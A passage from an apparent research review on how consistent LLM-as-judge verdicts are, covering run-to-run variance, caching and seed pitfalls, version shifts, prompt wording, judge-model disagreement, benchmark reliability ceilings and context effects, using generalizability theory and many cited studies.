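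Special software can make the order of the sums independent of the batch. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, used such software to run a model that ranked ten candidate solutions per request. Repeated rankings were identical 98.7% of the time on a quiet server, but only 89.3% of the time with eight other streams of requests running. Zhu and Zhang do not conclude that batching causes the variation at commercial providers, because customers can't observe how a provider groups their requests.

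Providers may also route identical requests to different machines, but this seems to matter less than the choice of model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) included the same model twice in a panel of judging models, through two providers. The disagreement caused by the route was between 1.4% and 5.0% of the disagreement between different current models.

The cases that change at temperature 0 are mostly close calls. In Tamba's study, one or two of seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail when the software could consider only the single most likely token. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found similar changes in judgments of which of two answers was safer, and points out that tiny numerical differences can alter a vote only if the model rates the two answers almost equally. A change of verdict at temperature 0 is therefore evidence that the case is a close call.

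### Why some studies find stable verdicts and others do not

Zhu and Zhang reported two of the lowest figures for repeatability. In their first experiment, a model saw part of the working for an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that the final answer was right. Each problem had four candidate solutions. When the researchers repeated some of the problems in the same session, the probabilities typically changed by only 0.007, but the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings of the four candidates was 0.40, far below the minimum of 0.90 the researchers had set in advance.

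This happened because the candidates differed so little. For about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was no difference in correctness to rank them by. The smallest gap between two candidates' probabilities was typically about 3 in 10 billion. A change of 0.007 doesn't affect the order when candidates are far apart, but with gaps that small it can put them in almost any order.

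In their second experiment, Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 requests to rank ten solutions, then sent byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. The model returned exactly the same ranking for 78 of them. This 0.78 is the share of exact matches, not a correlation. Exact matching is a strict test because ten solutions form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbours is enough to break the match. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. Zhu and Zhang first described the changes as overnight drift, but abandoned that explanation when further tests gave a median of 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 for repeats on another day. The same test on four providers gave medians from 0.74 to 0.88.

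Reliability also depends on how much the cases differ. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a variance of about 0.36 on a ten-point scale. If the answers' average scores had a variance of 4, the reliability of a single score would be 4 / 4.36, or 0.92. If they had a variance of 0.1, it would be 0.22. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 points, and found intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 for the two models. Sunkavalli's essays ranged from weak to strong, so the same kind of noise reduced reliability less.

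High consistency figures often describe averages over many cases. In *ListQA* (2026), a judging model marked 9,045 answers from each of three other models five times at temperature 0.7. The overall results varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 10% to 14% of the answers got different marks across the five runs. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can rebuild scientific figures in PowerPoint. The agents' average scores moved by at most 0.4 points over three runs, but scores for a single task had a typical standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points. Averaging over thousands of cases cancels most of the variation between runs, which is fine for comparing AI agents but does not make the judgment of a single loan applicant more consistent.

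Even averages are not stable enough to compare things that are close. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 claims, such as one model outperforming another on a benchmark, by re-running the judging ten times with each of several models. One claim held in all ten re-runs with a Gemini model, but in only five with Claude Haiku and four with each of two versions of Claude Sonnet.

Consistency across repeated calls also depends on the kind of question. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judging multi-episode drama, three repeated calls agreed on which version was better for only about 30% of items. Agreement was higher for decisions about fatal flaws, ranging from 67% to 87% depending on the method and on whether the answer was yes or no.

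A coarse verdict can also hide changes that matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues had small models act as clinical agents that order tests and medication from patient records. At temperature 0.7, one model placed at least one order in 43 groups of five runs under identical conditions, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of those groups, all five runs failed the benchmark. Recording only passes and fails would have made the model look perfectly consistent in those 22 groups.

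### Stored answers that look like perfect consistency

A measured run variance of zero can result from an error in the experiment. Researchers often send requests through a *gateway*, software that passes them on to the model's provider. To save time and money, some gateways store answers in a *cache*. When they receive the same request again, they return the stored answer instead of passing the request on to the model.

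Anand received stored answers instead of new ones while collecting about 350,000 judgments for a generalizability analysis of AI benchmarks. At first, 99.8% of the repeated measurements were byte-for-byte copies, and the estimated run variance was zero. Anand could not have detected the fault from the scores alone, because a perfectly consistent model would have produced the same data. The study had also logged the *response identifier*, a code attached to each answer a provider generates, and this revealed the problem. Copies of a stored answer share an identifier, while separately generated answers should have different ones even if their text is the same.

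Copied scores affect more than the run component. An investigator who averages five copies as if they were independent scores divides the run variance by five, although there is only one score. Every copy also repeats whatever the first run happened to add to the case's score, so the analysis assigns that variation to the interaction between the case and the conditions. This makes the wording or the judging model look more erratic than it is.

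A fixed *seed*, the starting value for the software's random number generator, can have a similar effect, because reusing it makes the generator produce the same numbers again. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that five runs with one seed are a single draw repeated five times. Reusing a seed helps to reproduce an experiment, but it does not show how much the answer would vary with other seeds. On a busy server, the answer can change even with the same seed, since the seed does not affect the arithmetic.

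### Changes over days and versions

Zhu and Zhang repeated the comparison over five more days in August 2026 and again found almost the same agreement between days (0.810) as within them (0.815). Some days were a little less stable than others, with medians from 0.78 to 0.825, but the researchers could not have predicted which ones from anything they recorded.

New versions have much larger effects. A provider may train a successor and give it the old name, so customers who use a general name, an *alias*, can be moved to a new model without changing anything. A provider may also keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and change the software or hardware that runs it. A name with a date usually refers to fixed weights, but Anthropic warns that changes in its infrastructure can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

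Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the 977 Portuguese essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could plausibly explain. Newer models were not consistently harsher or more lenient, and the two version changes within the Claude Sonnet family shifted marks in opposite directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen marks fall by 133 points with no change in the quality of the writing. Because Sunkavalli used the models through one company's service, the shifts may partly reflect changes in how that service ran them.

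Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, which would have made the shifts hard to notice. Re-marking a fixed set of essays is still a more direct check. With 20 essays marked by both versions, a simple statistical test would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays.

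For a generalizability analysis, a new version is best treated as another judging model rather than another run. If scores from both versions go into the same cell, the difference between them inflates the run component, σ²(r), and the D-study wrongly predicts that more runs of the current version would average it out. If one version scored most of one group's applications, the difference between versions could look like discrimination.

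*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) argues that a new version of a judge model can independently change the zero point of the scale, how the criteria affect the score, and how well the judge tells cases apart. It recommends testing the new version on a fixed set of known cases before using it. If only the zero point has moved, adding or subtracting a constant is enough. If cases have changed rank, a constant cannot restore their order, and the user has to score the old cases again. If the new version can no longer tell the cases apart, the user should not rely on its scores.

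Some providers return a *system fingerprint*, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced an answer, but users cannot count on it to reveal such changes. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and pairs of answers with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than other pairs. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but only 88% of its repeated rankings matched.

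### What averaging over runs can repair

Averaging repeated runs effectively reduces the variance from random sampling. At temperature 1, the average of many runs of the invented loan model approaches 77.9, and averaging just four runs cuts the variance from 5.9 to about 1.5. At temperature 0 on a quiet server, extra runs return the same 78 and add no information.

For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is a majority vote. Yagubyan calculated how often a vote over fewer runs would match the vote over all 50. A single run matched 87% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%. But among the less stable half of the pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. Close calls take many runs to settle. If a model approves an application with a probability of 60%, a majority of 11 independent runs will approve it only about 75% of the time. More runs would make the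 decision more predictable without strengthening the model's preference for approval.

Combining repeated answers produced consistent rankings in one of Zhu and Zhang's two experiments but not in the other. When they simulated combining five rankings of ten solutions by average position, two combined rankings matched exactly 98% of the time, up from about 80% for single rankings. For the nearly tied arithmetic solutions, they simulated up to 500 yes-or-no answers per measurement, or 748,000 calls in total. The typical correlation between rankings rose only to 0.57, and none of 500 simulated experiments met the requirement of 0.90. No number of runs can establish an order between candidates that the model rates exactly the same.

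Sunkavalli's variance components show that repeating requests to the same model may improve reliability only a little. On the Portuguese essays, differences between essays made up 60.2% of the variance and differences between runs 7.8%. The remaining 32% came from the judging models, partly because some were harsher than others and partly because they disagreed about particular essays. If any of the 12 models would have been acceptable, one run of one model has a Φ of 0.60. An unlimited number of runs would raise it to 0.602 / (1 − 0.078), or 0.65. One run from each of three models would raise it to 0.82, because each additional model also adds a new run. Similarly, in Anand's benchmarks, a single run per combination of item and judging model was the best use of every budget tested.

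A stable average can also be inaccurate. Sunkavalli compared the models' errors on four sets of English essays with the difference between two trained human markers. The best model came closer to the human marks than the second marker did on one set and did worse on the other three. On the first set, marked from 1 to 6, the typical error was 0.85 points for the best model and 0.63 for the second marker. On the Portuguese exam, using 100 human-marked essays to correct each model's harshness cut the average error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. Most of the error remained because adding a constant to a model's scores does not correct its misjudgments of particular essays.

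## The wording of the instruction and the choice of judging model

Researchers who varied both the instruction and the judging model got very different results. Changes to the instruction accounted for less than 5% of the variance in one study and 36% in another, largely because the researchers counted different things as a change of wording.

### Which rewordings are admissible

A rewording is admissible if it keeps the criteria and the scale and changes only the phrasing, the order of the parts or the role that the instruction gives the model. For example, "Rate this application from 0 to 100" and "Give this application a score between 0 and 100" are the same instruction. Messing applies a similar rule, under which all versions share the task, the output format and the "reasoning mode" but differ in word choice and sentence structure. Messing also assumes that no version is systematically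 better than the others. If one were, the user should choose it.

Other changes in wording are harder to classify because they may change the question. Suppose a bank's second instruction also tells the model to consider how long the applicant has been in the same job. Applicants who have held the same job for years will now score higher, as they should, and counting that change as error would make the model look less consistent than it is. Roles can have a similar effect. Telling the model "You are a loan officer" is harmless, but adding "very cautious" sets a stricter standard even if the listed criteria stay the same.

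An instruction to reason step by step before scoring leaves the criteria and the scale unchanged, but it fails Messing's rule because it changes how the model arrives at the score. A bank that would accept scores produced either way can still include both kinds of instruction in a study. It would do better to treat the method of reasoning as a separate facet, so that its effect is not mixed with the effect of phrasing.

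Anand compared two ways of having judging models score answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for comparing AI systems. One used a general instruction and a scale from 0 to 5. The other used the benchmark's own instruction, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for questions on maths, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, questions and judging models, the share of variance that came from differences between the systems rose from 4.8% with the first to 8.4% with the second. Anand changed the instruction, scale and reference answers together, so the result does not show how much the scale alone mattered. But if one version separates the systems almost twice as well as the other, the two are not interchangeable, and users have good reason to prefer the one that separates them better.

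### Harsher wordings and wordings that reorder cases

Even an admissible rewording can make every score harsher, which is the main effect σ²(w), or reorder the cases, which is the interaction σ²(cw).

Messing measured the effects of wording and judging model with 150 free-text answers to political questions, which three models rated from 1 to 5 for how conservative they were. Differences in the average rating between five wordings accounted for 0.46% of the variance, and the interaction between wording and answer for 2.8%. Most of the small effect of rewording was therefore on the order of the answers, and a researcher who compared only the average ratings under each wording would have missed it.

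### A safety test with five wordings and three judging models

Messing's main study of judging models used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems respond safely to hazardous requests. Four systems answered 36 requests about topics such as self-harm and violent crime. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was safe, using five wordings of the instruction and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. The 50,760 judging requests cost about $12.

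The interaction between answer and judging model accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Variation between runs and other unexplained variation made up about 28%, and differences between the answers about 22%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Unlike the essay markers in Sunkavalli's study, the three models hardly differed in overall strictness, but they disagreed about which answers were unsafe. When Messing left out each model in turn, the interaction still accounted for between 33% and 45% of the variance, so no single model was responsible.

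If the user would have accepted other judging models, these shares imply a generalizability coefficient of about 0.22 for a single verdict. Averaging over five wordings would raise it to about 0.30, while averaging over three judging models, which takes only three requests, would raise it to about 0.44. The coefficients are low partly because the answers differed so little. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and the models agreed on most answers, so nearly all the variance comes from a few borderline answers. The shares also depend on Messing's use of a linear analysis for yes-or-no verdicts, which a later section examines.

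Messing tested whether differences in ability explain why the three models disagreed. Nine models, in three groups of three, judged 24 of the answers. The interaction between answer and model accounted for 23.8% of the variance for the original three models, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that differences in ability do not explain the disagreement, since the strongest models disagreed most. The result counts against that explanation, but 24 answers are too few to show that stronger models disagree more in general. The original three models' share was 43.9% on the full set and 23.8% on this subset, so it evidently depends heavily on which answers are in the sample.

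The estimate for wording is probably too low. A language model wrote four of the five wordings by paraphrasing the fifth, which was the benchmark's own instruction. These paraphrases are likely to be more alike than instructions that several researchers would write independently, and similar instructions tend to produce similar scores. Messing therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound, though with only five wordings it could also be too high. Changes in layout, which paraphrasing usually doesn't introduce, can matter far more. Messing cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy on a test by up to 76 percentage points.

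### What the next request should vary

Messing used the variance components to predict how precisely different designs would estimate the overall proportion of safe answers. Doubling the number of answers would cut the variance of the estimate by 38.7%. Adding five more runs of each combination would cut it by less than 0.1%, and using one judging model instead of three would increase it by 106%.

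The usual design judges each answer once, with one wording and one model. Using three wordings and three models would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three models and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 3%. A team with a fixed budget could judge fewer answers with more models, which lowers the standard error by up to 9% at the same cost.

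The best use of a budget depends on the data. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, where an answer key replaces the judging model. Differences in difficulty between questions were the largest variance component, at 43.4%, so the first priority was to use more questions. Once all 200 questions were in use, repeating the same wording hardly helped, but adding new wordings still reduced the error. At equal cost, this strategy produced about half the error of the standard approach.

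A precise average can still be wrong, so Messing also compared the models' verdicts with human judgments. Nine people and three models judged which country each of 50 texts about state institutions favoured. Across 45 combinations of model, wording and temperature, agreement with the human majority ranged from 66% to 84%, averaging 76.3%. Averaging over models and temperatures raised agreement to about 80%, which was better than 73% of the single combinations. The best single combination still did better than the averaged verdicts, but a researcher without human judgments could not have identified it.

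The disagreements also showed where the models were likely to be wrong. The models matched the human majority every time on the third of texts whose verdicts varied least between combinations, but only 54.6% of the time on the third that varied most. This suggests that a few additional wordings and models can identify the cases that a person should check, even when the budget does not allow them for every case.

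Using multiple judging models also makes a benchmark harder to exploit. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale without any real improvement. Averaging over eight wordings reduced that gain by 12%, and averaging over three judging models reduced it by 30%.

### Ten instructions for one plastic bottle

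Wording had a far larger effect in another study. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten instructions, 100 times each. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer. The choice of instruction accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and the choice of model for 41%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 51%.

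These models were generating ideas, so the study does not measure the consistency of verdicts. Of the ten instructions, one was a baseline, four made minor changes to it, and five used different strategies for getting better ideas, so they were not all paraphrases.

| Instruction | Type | Average originality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for ideas | Baseline | 3.49 |
| With spelling errors | Minor change | 3.48 |
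| No titles or colons | Minor change | 3.51 |
| Information in another order | Minor change | 3.59 |
| Different phrasing | Minor change | 3.63 |
| One example | Strategy | 3.48 |
| Think step by step | Strategy | 3.46 |
| Avoid generic ideas | Strategy | 3.81 |
| Think across domains and be bold | Strategy | 3.88 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | Strategy | 3.89 |

The three instructions with the highest averages all push the model towards unusual ideas. The equivalent in a judging task would be an instruction that adds a new criterion. The averages for all ten instructions have a variance of about 0.030, compared with about 0.004 for the baseline and its four minor changes. If the other components stayed the same, using only those five instructions would reduce the instruction's share of the variance from 36% to roughly 8%. Even 8% may be too high an estimate for pure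 rewording, because the rephrased and reordered versions also place more emphasis on inventive ideas.

The instructions also changed the ranking of the models. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 for originality when the instruction described it as the most creative person on the planet, but eleventh when told to think step by step. Such interactions between model and instruction accounted for another 12% of the variance in originality.

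The small share for the number of ideas understates the effect of the instruction's wording. The "most creative person" instruction cut the average from 58 ideas to 20. The wording accounts for little of the variance because the models differed even more, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT-5.2, and because some models' answers varied greatly from run to run.

### Essay marks and ratings of teaching

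*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compares judging models with trained people. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese for tasks from the American exam. Two of the exam's human markers and seven models, all now old, scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two tasks of each type and two markers, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human markers and 0.71 for the models.

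The models differed less in harshness than the human markers did, but this did not make their rankings more reliable. For stories, the models and the human markers differed most in the component that combines the interaction between student, task and marker with unexplained error, which was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the humans. A model might therefore favour one student's first story and another student's second. Each model scored each text only once, so the analysis cannot separate this kind of disagreement from variation between runs.

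The models would look more reliable on a more conventional measure, the correlation between two models marking the same email task, which was an estimated 0.65. That measure treats the task as fixed, so a student's strength on that particular task counts as signal. If the student could equally well have received a different email task, the reliability of one model's score was only 0.29. For human markers, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.54.

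The study gave the models only one set of instructions for each task, so it cannot show how much the wording mattered. The published instructions for one of the story tasks mistakenly describe the score levels partly in terms of an email. Another admissible wording might have corrected this, and the models might then have agreed more.

Combining human and model markers sometimes helped. One human and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. But for emails, adding a second model to one human and one model reduced reliability, because all markers had equal weight and the models then determined two-thirds of the score. The benefit of adding a marker depends on that marker's quality as well as the number of markers.

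*Knowledge without Wisdom* analyses a different quantity, the squared difference between a model's rating of a lesson and an estimate of how much the teacher's students had learned. Sixteen models rated transcripts of American primary school maths lessons. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variance in the squared difference, and the choice of prompting method for about 2%. Larger shares came from interactions that involved the transcript, so different models went wrong on different lessons.

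The estimate for prompting is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. The researchers interpret the long upper tail as a sign of brittleness, meaning that some prompts occasionally cause large errors. But one would also expect an interval that wide from a study with only a few prompting methods. Based on these data, prompting could be almost irrelevant or the largest source of error.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of human experts. Combining the models often made the ratings a worse guide to how much students learned, even when only the lessons on which three models agreed were used. Adding models to a panel does not remove a mistake they share, as with the length bias in Kishore's simulation.

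### Why the shares differ between studies

The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable:

| Study | What the researchers analysed | Instructions | Share from wording | Share from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Verdicts of safe or unsafe | Five versions, mostly machine paraphrases | Under 5% | 44% |
| Messing | Ideology ratings from 1 to 5 | Five versions, mostly machine paraphrases | 3% | 14% |
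| Haase and colleagues | Originality of ideas | Ten instructions, five with a new strategy | 36% | 41% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | The same ten | 4% | 51% |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom* | Squared error of lesson ratings | Several prompting methods | 2% | 7% |

Messing's figures include interactions with the case, whereas the others are main effects only. More importantly, each share is a fraction of the total variance, including any differences between cases. In the ideology study, differences between the answers made up 72% of the variance, which left little for other sources. Haase and colleagues used only one object, a plastic bottle, so their total contained no differences between cases. If they had used several objects that differed in how easily they inspire original ideas, the same instructions would have accounted for a smaller share.

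A low percentage for wording in one study is therefore weak evidence about another task, and running a small pilot is safer. Messing found that a $16 pilot, with 30 ideology answers and three wordings, ranked the main components in the same order of importance as the full study, which cost $75. The pilot underestimated the variance of the average rating by about a quarter, so it was more useful for choosing which facet to vary than for estimating the exact reliability. It was also an easy test, because Messing drew the pilot from the full study's data.

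### A ceiling that more questions cannot raise

The cases so far have mostly been single answers or essays. A benchmark usually ranks the AI systems that produced the answers, so the object of measurement is the system, and the test questions become a facet. Anand shows that adding more questions is not enough to make the ranking reliable when there is only one judging model.

Write *s* for the system, *i* for the question, *j* for the judging model and *e* for the variation between runs. With n_i questions, n_j judging models and n_r runs, the relative error variance is

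σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_j n_r)

The term σ²(sj) is the variance from judging models' preferences for particular systems, such as a liking for one system's style that affects its scores on every question. With one judging model, n_j is 1. As the number of questions grows, the other three terms shrink towards zero, but σ²(sj) stays the same. The generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

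σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

For MT-Bench, Anand estimated σ²(s) at 0.044 and the ceiling at 0.60, which implies a σ²(sj) of about 0.029. Adding questions would only make the measurement of the judging model's preferences more precise. The same algebra applies to human judges.

Anand calculated the ceilings for 42 systems on three public benchmarks. A fourth set covered somewhat different systems and used questions selected because systems' answers to them differed in quality. The full panel of nine judging models included six current models from two companies, one deliberately weak model, one outdated model and a duplicate that Anand reached through another provider. Each ceiling applies to a single judging model from the panel, not to the panel's average.

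| Questions | Ceiling, nine models | Ceiling, six current models | Judges needed for 0.80, nine models | Judges needed for 0.80, six current models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three runs. Whether a single judge is good enough depends heavily on which models the user considers admissible. None of the estimated ceilings reaches 0.80 with the nine-model panel, but three of the four do with current models. Anand concludes that one current model cannot reach 0.80 on MT-Bench with any number of questions. That conclusion is too firm, because the estimate is 0.798 with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

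Near the ceiling, small gains in reliability require far more questions or judges. With MT-Bench's own instruction and scale, reaching 0.75 takes 30 questions with two judges or 77 with one. Reaching 0.80 with one judge would take 860 questions according to an analysis of 38 questions, but an analysis of 33 of those questions found that no finite number would be enough. Improving the instrument can be more efficient than adding questions or judges. The change from the general instruction to MT-Bench's own, described earlier, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data and reduced the number of judges needed for 0.80 from 18 to 3.

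Additional judges help more if they differ from one another. In a separate test with five open-weight models, models from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as models from the same family. A panel from one company may therefore agree closely because its members share preferences. Anand also checked the assumption that averaging *k* judges divides σ²(sj) by *k*. In groups of two and three judges, the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value.

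These ceilings apply to systems that vary widely in ability. Among the top ten, neighbouring systems were only about 0.01 points apart on average, and one judge would put two neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, barely better than chance. Using three judges hardly reduced this error rate.

On an older set of news summaries, Anand found that the models disagreed less about the systems than human experts did, relative to the differences between the systems. The Chinese exam gave the opposite result, but it used older models and ranked students. Consistency did not make the models accurate. On the summaries, a larger design raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the models still identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

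### Choosing between two answers

Many benchmarks ask the judging model which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. Anand tested this format with 12 systems, comparing each system's answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's. Four judging models made every comparison twice in each order. After Anand dropped one system with incomplete data, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000).

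A direct comparison probably helps because the model does not have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. But the systems also varied widely in ability, and without the oldest ones the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, with an interval reaching as low as 0.824. Anand's claim that even the lower ends of the intervals exceed every ceiling for scores is true for the nine-model panel but not for the six current models, whose ceilings for scores went up to 0.929.

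Messing found the reverse in the ideology study. When three models chose the more conservative of two answers, the choice of judging model and its interaction with the case accounted for about 50% of the variance, compared with 14% for ratings from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in only 5% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the wording and temperature, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in 55% to 71%. Messing analysed individual choices, whereas Anand averaged each system's results over many questions and both orders. Judges can disagree about many individual pairs and still agree on which system wins more often.

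The order of the answers also affected the results in Anand's data. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons Anand collected. The advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one, so showing every system's answer first would not make the ranking fair.

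## Context that should not change the verdict

A request to a judging model contains an instruction, a case, and usually other material. The case consists of the facts that ought to count, such as an applicant's income or a patient's symptoms. *Context* is whatever else surrounds or presents those facts, such as the applicant's prose style, the applications listed before this one, or an earlier message in the same conversation. Names and other demographic cues could also count as context, but they form a separate facet because an auditor wants to measure their effect rather than average over it.

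In a D-study, context can contribute to error differently from wording. A bank can use one instruction for every applicant, so a harsh wording doesn't change the ranking. But each applicant writes in their own style. If a model gives lower scores to informal writing, informal writers drop in the ranking, so even the main effect of style counts as relative error. Running the model more times won't remove this error. The bank would have to rewrite each application in several styles and average the scores, and the rewriting could alter the facts.

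### Who decides that a detail is irrelevant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that differences in symptoms account for a variance of 4 in a clinic's urgency scores, differences in writing style for 2, and differences between repeated runs for 1. If the clinic considers style irrelevant, the reliability of the scores is 4/7, or 0.57. If it considers style a sign of how ill the patient is, the reliability of the same scores is 6/7, or 0.86. Treating style as context is therefore a decision about what should count, and reasonable people can disagree about it.

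People can disagree about whether a narrator's tone should change the verdict on a moral dilemma. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives an example in which the narrator questions a girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes the girlfriend severely anxious. Three of four models blamed no one when the story ended with the narrator asking whether this was wrong, but three of the four blamed the narrator when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the question. Someone who thinks we should judge only what people do would call this change an error, since the events are identical, while someone who thinks that being willing to doubt oneself is part of treating a partner well could defend it.

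A patient's writing style is harder to classify. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs during a conversation, includes anxious patients who exaggerate their symptoms and dismissive ones who play them down. Style doesn't change how urgent a case is, but a model has to account for it to judge the urgency correctly. A doctor could reasonably take "it's probably nothing" more seriously from a patient who always says so. A model that ignored style would be more stable but less accurate for these patients.

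The order of job candidates in a list should not affect the result if the order is random. But if a recruiter sorted the list by interview score, and the model has that information, there is some reason for it to favour the candidates at the top.

An earlier message is irrelevant only if the last message makes complete sense without it, and often it doesn't. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), leaving out the earlier part of a conversation materially changed the answer in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. But a previous chat about holiday plans should have no effect on a loan decision.

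Whether a model's own earlier answer should affect its verdict depends on how the model is used. *Same Facts, Different Updates* had models divide a medical resource between two patients, then asked again with one extra sentence about the patients. In three of four models, the extra sentence shifted the allocation differently depending on whether the first answer was still in the conversation, often in opposite directions. A hospital that wants each decision to rest on its own facts would count this as error, but one that wants later decisions to follow from earlier ones might accept some influence. Similarly, a company that follows precedent might accept the effect of past refund decisions that Yao and colleagues found.

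### Moral dilemmas told in eleven other ways

The largest of these experiments is the one that includes the tea story. The researchers took 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others decide who was at fault. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made eleven edited versions of each dilemma:

- Three had *surface edits*, such as an added remark about the weather.
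- Two changed the *viewpoint*. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon.
- Six added *persuasion cues*, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

Four models then judged who was at fault (the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one) or asked for more information, producing 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original.

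| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion cues | Any disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits seem to have a small effect of their own, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva are probably too generous to the models when they conclude that the edits had no more effect than noise between runs. The table's last column, which measures that noise, counts a dilemma if any of three runs disagreed. The other columns compare a single new verdict with the majority of those runs, which gives noise fewer chances to appear. A comparable noise figure would be roughly a third to two-thirds of the one in the table, or 3% to 6% overall. In at least one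 case the effect of the edit may have been justified, because it removed the narrator's height and weight from a dispute about body image.

The viewpoint figures probably overstate the effect of viewpoint. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Some of these flips may come from the wording of the instruction, because the researchers' templates show that models judged the original posts with the forum's own labels, such as "Not the Asshole", and the first-person rewrites with plainer ones about being in the wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can alter how deliberate an act seems, which is morally relevant.

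Several persuasion cues add relevant information to the case. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a new fact about the narrator's behaviour that a judge should consider. It flipped 12.1% of verdicts. Reporting that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification, which was meant to lower that share, raised it by 1.9 points.

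The direction of the flips shows whether an edit made the models harsher overall or affected different dilemmas differently. When the viewpoint changed, 1,852 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. This is a net shift of 598, or less than 3% of all verdicts on these versions. The other 2,508 changes cancel out in the average. A general shift in severity cannot explain them, because it would move verdicts in only one direction. They suggest a substantial interaction between context and case, although they also include noise between runs and any tendency of the four models to move in different directions.

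The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict, which is closer to changing the wording than the context. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instruction to the *system message*, the part of a request reserved for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Removing the instruction flipped 55.0%. The models then mostly offered sympathy and advice, and another model sorted these replies into the verdict categories. On a sample, its choices matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, so sorting errors probably account for some of the flips.

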